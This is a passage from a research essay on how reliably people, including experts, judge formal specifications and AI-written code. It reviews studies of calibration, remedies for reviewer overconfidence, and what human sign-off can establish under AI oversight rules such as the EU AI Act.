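Students working alone were overconfident by 68 percentage points, compared with 14 for those in groups. The groups' confidence was only five points higher, so they were better calibrated almost entirely because they made fewer errors, which is another example of the hard-easy effect. When Panko showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone whether they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands.

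In a second experiment, students' average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before they built a spreadsheet to 38% afterwards, although most got at least one of their two spreadsheets wrong. Panko suggests that people catch some mistakes as they work and take this as a sign of skill. An engineer who fixes a dozen errors found by a prover might likewise become more confident in the specification, even though the prover cannot check whether it matches what anyone intended.

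Before they started, 28 of these students learned how many earlier students had made errors on the same problems, and 27 did not. Seven of those 28 got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27. The difference is encouraging but could be due to chance (two-sided p ≈ 0.08).

Panko's participants were students, and Brown and Gould had no novices for comparison, so neither study shows how experience affects confidence. Two other experiments Panko describes suggest that experience has little effect on accuracy. In one, undergraduates had almost the same error rate as MBA students with extensive spreadsheet experience at work. In the other, people with more than 250 hours of experience searched a spreadsheet for errors faster than those with little or none, but did not find significantly more errors.

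### Judging assertions written by AI

Kaufman and Murali studied a task even closer to validating a specification. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions with assertions written by AI. Each assertion was a line of code that checks a function's output and raises an error if a condition fails, so it served as a small specification. Participants knew the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion described it accurately.

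Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. One function returns the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect assertion does not remove repeats from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two and raises an error. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion spotted the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

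This resembles the bias toward approval in the robot game, but the specifications that participants wrongly approved there were mostly too permissive. The incorrect assertions in this experiment were too strict, because they rejected at least one correct output. Engineers would often discover an overly strict assertion by running the code. People therefore seem to miss both kinds of error when they rely on reading.

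Participants also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behavior, a task closer to noticing that a specification is too permissive. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch. Kaufman and Murali conclude that programmers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones. However, programmers do so only slightly better than chance, which is a poor basis for approving a specification.

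Participants' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether their answers were right or wrong and whether or not the assertion was correct, so it would not have helped anyone decide which assertions to recheck. An English explanation of the assertion didn't improve accuracy. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99), even though they were right slightly less often.

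Ten more programmers explained their reasoning aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, they worked through an example that would break it, usually to confirm a suspicion. Someone who suspects nothing may never try such an example. Participants in the main experiment spent an average of 97 seconds on incorrect assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they caught.

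The researchers found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or experience writing assertions predicted accuracy. Each person judged about ten assertions, which makes individual accuracy hard to measure, and most had between one and ten years of experience. The researchers could have missed a modest benefit from experience, but they would probably have seen a large one.

### Belief in code written with AI

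Using an AI assistant can change how people judge their own code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five programming tasks with security risks. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one.

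| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Adding to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, people with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure code with AI rated its security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those who wrote insecure code without it. The assistant therefore seems to have raised confidence most clearly among people whose code was insecure, although very few people without AI wrote insecure encryption code.

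For example, the assistant gave one participant code that signed messages correctly but not securely. The participant fixed an error, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed. The tests checked whether the code worked and didn't cover security, but passing them must have reassured the participant.

The effect on security is less certain than it looks in the table. The control group is so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and controlled for background, the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). That analysis also seems to treat several answers from one person as independent. Codex is very old for an AI model, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models.

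In the same analysis, people who had taken a security class had about twice the odds of writing a secure solution (p = 0.049), and more years of programming were also associated with higher odds (p = 0.059). These results are too similar to show that one matters more than the other. People with security experience directly copied 9% of the AI's outputs on the encryption task, compared with 22% for other participants. On the database task, the figures were 7% and 25%. Knowing what can go wrong may have made people with security experience more selective.

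### Developers' estimates of their own speed

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with much more experienced developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one.

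Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The trial shows that developers can know a codebase extremely well and still misjudge how fast they work in it. Because it measured speed rather than correctness, it doesn't show that they misjudged the quality of their code, and it had no novices to compare them with. A likely reason for the error is that a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. The developers had years of feedback on whether their code worked but almost none on how AI changed their speed, which fits Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise that covers only part of a job.

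The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were an estimated 4% faster. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

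By July, METR's Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic. He based this on an eightfold increase in the amount of code they merged per day and assumed that the quality of each line had not changed. He presents the estimate as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree.

If the estimate for the ten returning developers is roughly right, a belief that AI makes them 20% faster would now be close to the truth. The belief would have become accurate because the tools improved, not because the developers got better at judging their speed. METR still treats such judgments with caution. Describing its May survey of AI users, METR (2026) says the most severe problem with surveys is that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

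### Seniority and confidence in recent research

Very few studies of AI-written code measure seniority, confidence and correctness together. In May 2026, *From Prompting to Verification* noted that nobody had directly measured how the gap between confidence and code quality varies with experience in AI-assisted programming. Kaufman and Murali's experiment, published two months later, comes closest, but it analyzes how experience relates to accuracy, not to the gap between accuracy and confidence.

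*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, provides some indirect evidence. Respondents with more years of experience said they read AI-written code more carefully, though the correlation was modest (0.27). Only a quarter of respondents said they read every line thoroughly before running it, and all but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. People who know they should read carefully may exaggerate how often they do.

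*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program, found little difference in how more and less experienced programmers checked AI-written code. More than half of the respondents said they ran it to see what happened. Those with less than about four years of experience trusted the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience trusted themselves more. If both surveys are right, experienced programmers may read code more closely while using much the same methods. Neither survey tested whether the experienced programmers' greater trust in themselves was justified.

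Seniority can also influence a review through the author's reputation. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they believed a junior programmer had written it. Telling them that the author had used AI had no such effect. The bias did not differ significantly between junior and senior reviewers, so there is no sign that experience reduced it. The same bias could lead reviewers at any level of experience to rate a specification more highly because a well-known logician wrote it.

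## Experiments on improving reviewers' accuracy and confidence

A better way of working might give reviewers a reliable sense of their own mistakes if training in logic doesn't. Researchers have asked people to draw the behavior a specification permits or to argue against their own answers, told them their scores, or given them software that shows or explains what a formula means. Some of these methods improved accuracy, calibration or resolution in at least one experiment. But very few of the participants were experts, and several of the experiments did not involve formal methods.

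### Drawing the robot's path

Hurley and colleagues tested an idea from teaching called active learning, in which students learn by carrying out a task rather than only reading about it. They recruited 55 adults, mostly from the general public, and had each judge ten specifications for a grid game in which a robot had 30 steps to reach its goal and its opponents stood still. The specifications contained 43 to 97 symbols, so most were longer than those in the experiment by Siu and colleagues. The specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" in place of symbols. Hurley and colleagues did not translate them fully into English, because the research on Z suggests that English leads readers to replace logic with everyday habits of reasoning.

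One group judged whether each specification was valid. A second group first had to support their answer by drawing three winning paths or one losing path. The third group did the same, but software checked each path and accepted only those that satisfied the specification. All participants earned $15 plus $2 for each correct answer.

| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment alone | 62% | 20 minutes |
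| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with automatic checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing roughly doubled the time people took, but the differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.453). The experiment could have detected only a large benefit, because the three groups had just 13 to 15 members each after excluding four participants who thought aloud and eight who gave up. Combining the two drawing groups gives a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +14 percentage points for their advantage in accuracy.

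The exclusions may also have hidden some of the benefit. Hurley and colleagues chose their criteria for "giving up" after seeing how people behaved. These criteria removed four of the 17 people who judged without drawing but only one of the 16 who had automatic checks, so dropping the least engaged people probably raised the first group's average the most.

Overall accuracy was 65%, which isn't directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier experiment because people there chose among three answers rather than two. If people guess at random when they don't know the answer, they knew about 30% of the answers in this experiment and about 18% in the earlier one. Both figures are far too low for approving a real system.

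### Why correct drawings went with wrong answers

Drawing paths exposed misreadings. Without automatic checks, 34% of the paths broke the specification, sometimes because a participant miscounted by one step or ignored whole parts of the formula. With checks, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths.

Yet people who drew paths correctly were not consistently better at validation. Correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with paths that satisfied the specification when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. Hurley and colleagues conclude that understanding a specification's constraints doesn't translate directly into being able to validate it.

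Much of this pattern follows from what participants had to draw. A valid specification permits no losing path, so someone who wrongly calls it invalid cannot draw a losing path that satisfies it. An invalid specification may still permit many winning paths, so someone who wrongly calls it valid can often draw three of them easily. Someone who rightly calls it invalid has a harder task, because they need a losing path that satisfies the specification. Without automatic checks, they could also draw a losing path that broke the specification and still get the answer right. People who answer "valid" therefore tend to draw paths that satisfy the specification, whether or not their answer is correct.

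The engineer's flawed specification for the five-by-five grid shows how this can mislead a careful reviewer. The reviewer could draw the two winning routes described earlier, then repeat one of them with a one-step wait at the start, which also wins. The reviewer would then have met all the experiment's requirements for an approval, with three wins supporting the wrong answer.

The automatic checks couldn't correct this, because they showed whether a path satisfied the formula, not whether the person's verdict was right. If the feedback account is right, this kind of feedback will do little to help people recognize permissive specifications.

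One participant took a more promising approach, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and asking whether the rules would let it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to find such cases. They also suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for behavior that follows the rules but defeats their purpose as part of their work.

### Confidence and scientific experience

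Hurley and colleagues expected drawing to improve what they call calibration. They planned to measure it by correlating confidence with correctness, which measures resolution in the sense used here. Average confidence did not differ significantly between the three groups, and no group was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

The group that drew paths without checks came closest to significance (p = 0.040, against a corrected threshold of 0.017), and Hurley and colleagues describe this method as promising. But with three tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 12% of the time. However, their test treated right and wrong answers as if they came from different people, so it can easily miss a small, consistent difference within each person, such as the one among the novices in the earlier experiment.

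The experiment also provides little evidence about experts. Only seven participants rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5, and familiarity had no significant effect on accuracy. If the true correlation were 0.279, as in the earlier experiment, a study with 43 people would detect it only about 44% of the time. Hurley and colleagues nevertheless cite the earlier experiment as showing that expertise "decouples accuracy from confidence", which is a stronger claim than a sample of 13 experts can support.

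Experience in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) was more common. People with more STEM experience were more confident, and the correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.530) than for right ones (0.320). Hurley and colleagues write that this confidence is "substantiated by better performance".

Their data don't support this. Across all participants, scientific experience had no significant effect on accuracy. The best evidence for an effect is a correlation of 0.599 among the 13 people who judged without drawing (p = 0.030), but that p-value is above the paper's significance threshold of 0.017. The correlation seemed weaker in the other two groups.

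If experienced people are right more often, they can reasonably be more confident in all their answers, since they don't know which ones are wrong. But greater accuracy wouldn't explain why experience is more closely tied to confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. If experience raises confidence more when people are wrong than when they are right, their confidence becomes less useful for finding mistakes.

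But the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Whether it is significant depends on how strongly people's confidence in their right answers correlates with their confidence in their wrong ones. If that correlation is 0.5, the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.13), but if it is 0.8, it is (p ≈ 0.02). Correlations also measure how consistently confidence rises with experience, not by how much. The experiment therefore doesn't show that scientific experience worsens resolution, but it gives no good reason to think that experienced people's extra confidence was justified.

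### How other remedies compare

Other researchers have tested remedies that a specification reviewer could adopt. The table compares their results with those for drawing paths.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Calibration | Resolution | Experts tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing permitted paths | No clear change | Not measured | No clear change | Very few |
| Listing reasons against one's answer | No clear change | Better | No clear change | No |
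| Feedback after every answer | No change | No clear change | Better | No |
| Scoring reviewers on planted errors | Untested | Untested | Untested | No |
| Automatic counterexamples | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes, but only for their opinions |
| Translating formulas back into English | Better, for AI judges | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Displaying verified proofs step by step | No comparison group | Not measured | Not measured | No |
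| AI explanations | Better on one task, no change on another | More confidence without more accuracy on one task | Not measured | No |

### Listing reasons against one's answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they prefer. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Each person answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. The results cover the 68 people who used the probability scale properly:

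| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence, calibration and the Brier score improved significantly, while the changes in accuracy and resolution could be due to chance. Almost two-thirds of the drop in overconfidence came from the extra correct answers, and the rest from lower confidence.

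A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Everyone chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Only those who wrote just a reason against their answer improved significantly, with calibration error falling from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing a reason in favor had almost no effect, probably because people were already thinking of such reasons. People also found it difficult to argue against their own answers, and 11 of the 66 asked to do so wrote only or mostly reasons in favor.

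Three winning paths are reasons to approve a specification. The drawing task therefore asked people who were about to approve one to give supporting reasons, which made no difference in Koriat and colleagues' experiment. To match the version of that experiment that worked more closely, every reviewer would have to try to construct a losing path before approving anything, which Hurley and colleagues did not test.

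Listing reasons seems better at lowering people's confidence in general than at showing them which answers to doubt. Afterward, their confidence still correlated with the strength of the first reason they gave for their chosen answer (0.66), but not with the strength of the reasons against it. A manager who uses reviewers' confidence to decide which specifications to recheck needs it to reflect both.

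A failed search for a losing path is also hard to interpret. Suppose half of all specifications are flawed, as in the CLEVER benchmark, and a reviewer catches 60% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 specifications, the reviewer approves 50 good ones and 20 flawed ones, so confidence in each approval should be about 71%. If only 3% are flawed, it should be about 99%. To be well calibrated, reviewers have to know how common flaws are and how often they catch them, and they can't learn either by reading the formula.

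### Feedback and planted errors

Feedback can teach people how often they are right. Koriat and colleagues describe a training program in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with calibration feedback after each session. Average calibration error fell from 0.015 to 0.005. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, which suggests that people mostly learned to report different numbers. The improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, so practice on general knowledge might do little for someone who reviews formulas.

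Feedback on each answer had a different effect in an experiment on visual judgment. In *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, Baranski and Petrusic (1994) had 20 undergraduates compare the distances of two short lines from a marker on a screen. Each student made 384 judgments and stated their confidence in each one. After each confidence rating, half the students saw the word "Correct" or "Incorrect".

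| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.7% | 74.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Resolution | 0.002 | 0.013 |

Only resolution improved significantly. Without feedback, students often reported needlessly low confidence on easy comparisons. With feedback, their confidence better predicted which answers were right, although a resolution of 0.013 is still small compared with the maximum of about 0.19 at this level of accuracy.

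Baranski and Petrusic report that another research team found better resolution on knowledge questions after giving people detailed feedback at the end of each session. They leave open whether feedback after every answer would help outside visual tasks. Brief training improved both calibration and resolution in the forecasting tournament, which gives some reason for optimism, but none of these studies tested formal methods experts.

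Giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy requires cases where the correct answer is known. An organization could create such cases by planting flawed specifications among the real ones, then tell reviewers afterwards which flaws they had missed. If reviewers also stated their confidence, the organization could estimate their calibration and resolution as well as their detection rate.

Researchers in the medical and programming experiments described earlier planted errors to measure people's performance, not to improve it, so we don't yet know whether regular scoring would make specification reviewers better. Measuring one reviewer accurately would also take many cases, because someone who catches 12 of 20 planted flaws could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, which would make reviewers look better than they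 are.

### Showing reviewers what a specification permits

Even when engineers haven't formalized what they want, software can generate examples of permitted behavior for a person to judge. A reviewer who never pictured the robot next to its opponent would recognize the problem immediately on seeing it in an example.

In the grid game, even randomly chosen examples would usually reveal the flaw. If each plan ends when the robot reaches the goal, 8,508 plans satisfy the engineer's flawed specification, and 6,374 of them lose. A reviewer who saw one of these plans at random would see the robot lose about 75% of the time, and two plans would reveal the flaw about 94% of the time. People who draw their own paths miss the flaw because they start with sensible routes. Rarer flaws would require more examples. If only 1% of permitted plans lost, a reviewer would need to watch 69 plans for an even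 chance of seeing a loss.

Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers varied paths that only just satisfy the specification. They can be found because STL measures how far a path is from breaking a formula. If the rule is d > 1 and the smallest distance is 2, the margin is 1. Such paths could reveal thresholds that are slightly wrong. In the grid game, though, all 8,508 plans satisfy the specification with a margin of 1, including those that lose. The robot enters the danger zone only after the first rule has expired, and the margin doesn't reflect events outside a rule's time interval. The variety of the examples would matter more here than how close they come to breaking the rules.

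There is little evidence from studies of people. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) reports on 13 engineers familiar with formal methods. They first saw the output of a model checker, a program that searches a design for violations of its specification, and then a version that explained the counterexample. All 13 agreed that the explanation made them more confident in their understanding. The study had no separate control group, and these answers don't show whether the engineers understood correctly.

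How software displays an example may matter too. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) compared custom diagrams of examples that a specification allows with the standard display in Alloy, a specification tool. In one test of how well people understood the specifications, neither correctness (p = 0.11) nor speed (p = 0.34) differed significantly between the two displays.

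### Translating formulas back into English

A reviewer who already knows what a formula is supposed to mean may read that meaning into it. To try to prevent this, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two AI models. The first translates the specification into English without seeing the original requirement. The second compares this translation with the requirement without seeing the specification.

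In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list. The specification looks reasonable, but the translation describes a result that contains every element except the last, which makes the mistake obvious. The method would probably also catch the engineer's error in the grid game if the original requirement was that the robot must never go near the opponent, since the translation would limit the rule to steps 0 to 6.

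Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. They scored it by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it flagged. It scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, compared with 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model given both the requirement and the specification. Some of this gain came from better instructions, because giving the single model the same list of harmless differences and common errors raised its score to between 83.0% and 88.9%. In a variant where the second model was also given the specification, the method's advantage over the single model with this list almost disappeared for the strongest AI judge.

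The method improves the accuracy of AI judges, but Amster and colleagues did not test whether it helps human reviewers. English versions of formulas did not make people more accurate in the robot game, and neither did English explanations in the experiment on Python assertions. But participants in both experiments had to work out how a robot or program could behave, which is harder than comparing two descriptions.

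Reviewers would also need to know how much to trust the result. In Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, the method flagged 94.5% of faulty specifications and accepted 91.7% of faithful ones. If half of all specifications are faulty, about 6% of the ones it accepts will be faulty. If only 3% are faulty, about three in four of its warnings will be false alarms.

These rates may not hold for real mistakes, because many of the faulty specifications came from deliberate changes, such as negating a statement. But the same collection could supply planted errors for human reviewers. It includes 182 flawed Dafny cases that all pass verification. It also includes specifications that look different but mean the same thing, so reviewers couldn't score well just by noticing that someone had edited a formula.

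### Checking a verified proof step by step

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied how people use formal verification without learning a formal language. Students write a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the system translates each step into Lean and tries to verify it. It also translates the Lean version back so that students can check whether the system verified what they meant. The study covered 23 students in a linear algebra course, none of whom could write a Lean proof.

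The students were fairly good at this check, agreeing with expert graders on 87% of the steps that the system had translated faithfully and 83% of those it had not. But the system's translations were least reliable for incorrect steps, where students needed them most. It changed the meaning of 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. This often happened because a small mistake made the Lean version unusable, so the system corrected the mistake and verified the corrected version. In three cases, students missed a change in meaning, usually because the system had marked the step as verified.

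Guo and colleagues asked students to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before submitting each proof and to explain how it changed afterwards. When students doubted a proof, they were not immediately reassured to learn that the system had verified all of it. Their confidence rose as they checked that each verified step matched what they had meant. This is how confidence should respond to evidence, but the researchers had no comparison group and did not test whether the final ratings distinguished correct proofs from incorrect ones.

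Specification reviewers may find the same check harder because they often have to work out what someone else intended, while the students had just written their proofs and knew what they had meant. Experts graded the study's results but did not take part as users.

### Explanations from AI

An AI explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles by working out the missing part of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer and confidence each time.

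| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation slightly increased their confidence (p = 0.010) without improving their accuracy.

Explanations did much better in another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, where 80 people answered logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its written explanations scored 72.5%. The explanations helped people reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones. People who saw them corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't.

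Readers can check a written argument about a logic question line by line, which may be harder with an explanation of a visual pattern. But the logic experiment also used a newer AI model, so better explanations could account for some of the difference. Validating a specification is more like checking an answer to a logic question, so a good explanation might help. Even so, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

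In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025), 16 undergraduates wrote one specification without ChatGPT and a similar one with it. The specifications written with ChatGPT were no more correct, and students who trusted it less tended to write better specifications. Distrust may have made them more careful, or the stronger students may have been better at recognizing ChatGPT's mistakes.

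Confident people may also ignore advice that would have helped them. In the puzzle experiment, each point of initial confidence reduced the odds that a participant would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%. Participants knew the AI was right about 76% of the time, roughly twice their own rate. If formal methods experts respond the same way, the high confidence they showed in the robot game could make them less likely than novices to accept a correction, whether or not they need it.

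## What expert sign-off can establish in AI oversight

Lawmakers, military testers and AI safety researchers rely on people to judge whether an AI system, or the specification it follows, is acceptable. Their rules and proposals describe what a reviewer should know or be able to do, but rarely require evidence of how often the reviewer is wrong.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which led even very experienced radiologists to follow wrong advice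 in the mammography experiment.

The duties in Article 14 are meant to make good oversight possible. A supplier might meet them by providing a clear display, a manual and a stop button, without showing that overseers notice wrong outputs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) paraphrases the duties as abilities that oversight staff should have. That reading is closer to a performance standard, but Article 14 doesn't set a success rate.

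A separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". It doesn't mention a test or a record of past errors. *TechDispatch on human oversight* (2025) also lists expertise among the qualities an operator should have. A deployer could reasonably treat a degree or years of experience as proof of competence, but neither reliably predicted accuracy in the studies of clinicians and programmers.

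Neither provision applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment also weakened organizations' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now requires only that they take measures to support that understanding.

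Most of these overseers will judge a system's individual outputs, not formal specifications, so the evidence on clinicians is closer to their work than the evidence on logic.

### A military guide to testing autonomous systems

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which offers non-binding advice to test teams, deals with specifications more directly. One of its examples is a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. If engineers write that the arm must not contact objects and must grasp the tool, no behavior can satisfy both rules. If they instead list the objects it must not contact, the arm may hit anything they forgot to include. The guidebook attributes such mistakes to engineers who lack expertise in autonomy.

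Its remedy is more expertise. It recommends formal methods "where possible", with careful documentation of assumptions, and acknowledges that this takes specialists. It also claims that formal verification ensures that requirements are complete and consistent. Software can find the contradiction between the two rules about the arm, but it can't detect that an object is missing from the list unless someone has described that object elsewhere. The specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were also believed to be complete, but half of them had errors.

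The guidebook suggests testing autonomous systems against standards for human operators, certifying them one task at a time, and tracking their failures and incorrect decisions over time. But its advice on requirements, formal verification and certification doesn't include measuring how often the people who approve a specification are wrong.

### Safety proofs that depend on a specification

Some researchers want stronger assurance than testing can provide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components: a world model of how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The verifier could produce a proof or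 an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The world model should cover every possible effect that matters to the specification, though it can omit the rest, and it should be conservative where feasible. For a delivery robot that must never enter a stairwell, engineers might assume that the wheels can slip on any floor. If the model left out slipping, their proof could be flawless and the robot could still slide down the stairs.

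People have to judge both the specification and the world model. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires a quantitative guarantee about the AI system, but it does not require any measurement of the people who make these judgments.

Critics have focused on this dependence. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach has "just moved [the original safety problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spend their time on threat modeling, asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme skepticism about claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the position paper, describes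 these as the two most substantive critiques.

Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if it leaves people with something easier to check. Mathematicians could confirm the statement of the Riemann hypothesis far more easily than 17 million lines of proof. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a defender of the approach argues that engineers don't have to verify software in general, because they can design AI systems to be verifiable. Another commenter, who also favors proofs about code, considers the proposals "wildly unrealistic" but says a proof can show, for example, that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. A reviewer could probably check that rule in a few minutes, while a rule against harming people would take far longer and reviewers might never agree on it.

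AI has become much better at writing proofs since 2024, which weakens any objection based on how hard proofs are to produce. It also makes the critics' point about the world model and the specification more important, because those are increasingly the parts most likely to be wrong. But threat modeling has a similar weakness, since an expert can leave a threat off a list as easily as a condition out of a specification.

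### How much an approval is worth

An approval is useful to the extent that reviewers approve valid specifications more often than invalid ones. Suppose that 90% of the specifications submitted to an organization are valid. A weak reviewer approves 80% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones, while a strong reviewer approves 95% and 20%. Each of them reviews 1,000 specifications:

| | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
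|---|---|---|
| Valid specifications approved | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Invalid specifications approved | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of approved specifications that are valid | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| Share of rejected specifications that are valid | 81.8% | 36.0% |

Approval from the weak reviewer raises the probability that a specification is valid from 90% to about 92%, while approval from the strong reviewer raises it to about 98%.

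The calculation is simpler with odds. Before the review, the odds that a specification is valid are 9 to 1. An approval multiplies them by the reviewer's approval rate for valid specifications divided by their approval rate for invalid ones. For the weak reviewer this ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, raising the odds to 12 to 1. For the strong reviewer it is 95/20, or 4.75, raising them to almost 43 to 1. If a reviewer approves everything, the ratio is 1 and their approval leaves the odds unchanged.

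These rates are invented, but the weak reviewer is plausible. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and about 51% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.45. Approval from a reviewer with those rates would raise a prior probability of 90% to about 93%. The affirmation bias in the robot game would have a similar effect.

As in the robot game, overall accuracy can be misleading. The weak reviewer judges 76% of the specifications correctly, while someone who approved all of them unread would judge 90% correctly. An organization therefore needs to know how often a reviewer approves correct specifications and how often they approve faulty ones.

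The same arithmetic limits what a safety proof can establish. Suppose a verifier shows that the chance of violating a specification is at most one in a million, but the only evidence for the specification is the weak reviewer's approval. The specification still has an 8% chance of being invalid. If it is invalid, the system might still behave well, just as a robot with a flawed specification may happen to follow a winning path, but the proof does not rule out the bad outcomes.

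Organizations often respond to doubts about one reviewer by adding another. If a second weak reviewer also approves, and the two reviewers' errors are independent, the probability that the specification is valid rises from 92% to 94% (odds of 16 to 1). If the two always agree, the second approval adds no information. Six independent weak reviewers would all have to approve to match one strong reviewer's approval, and requiring all six approvals would block about 74% of valid specifications.

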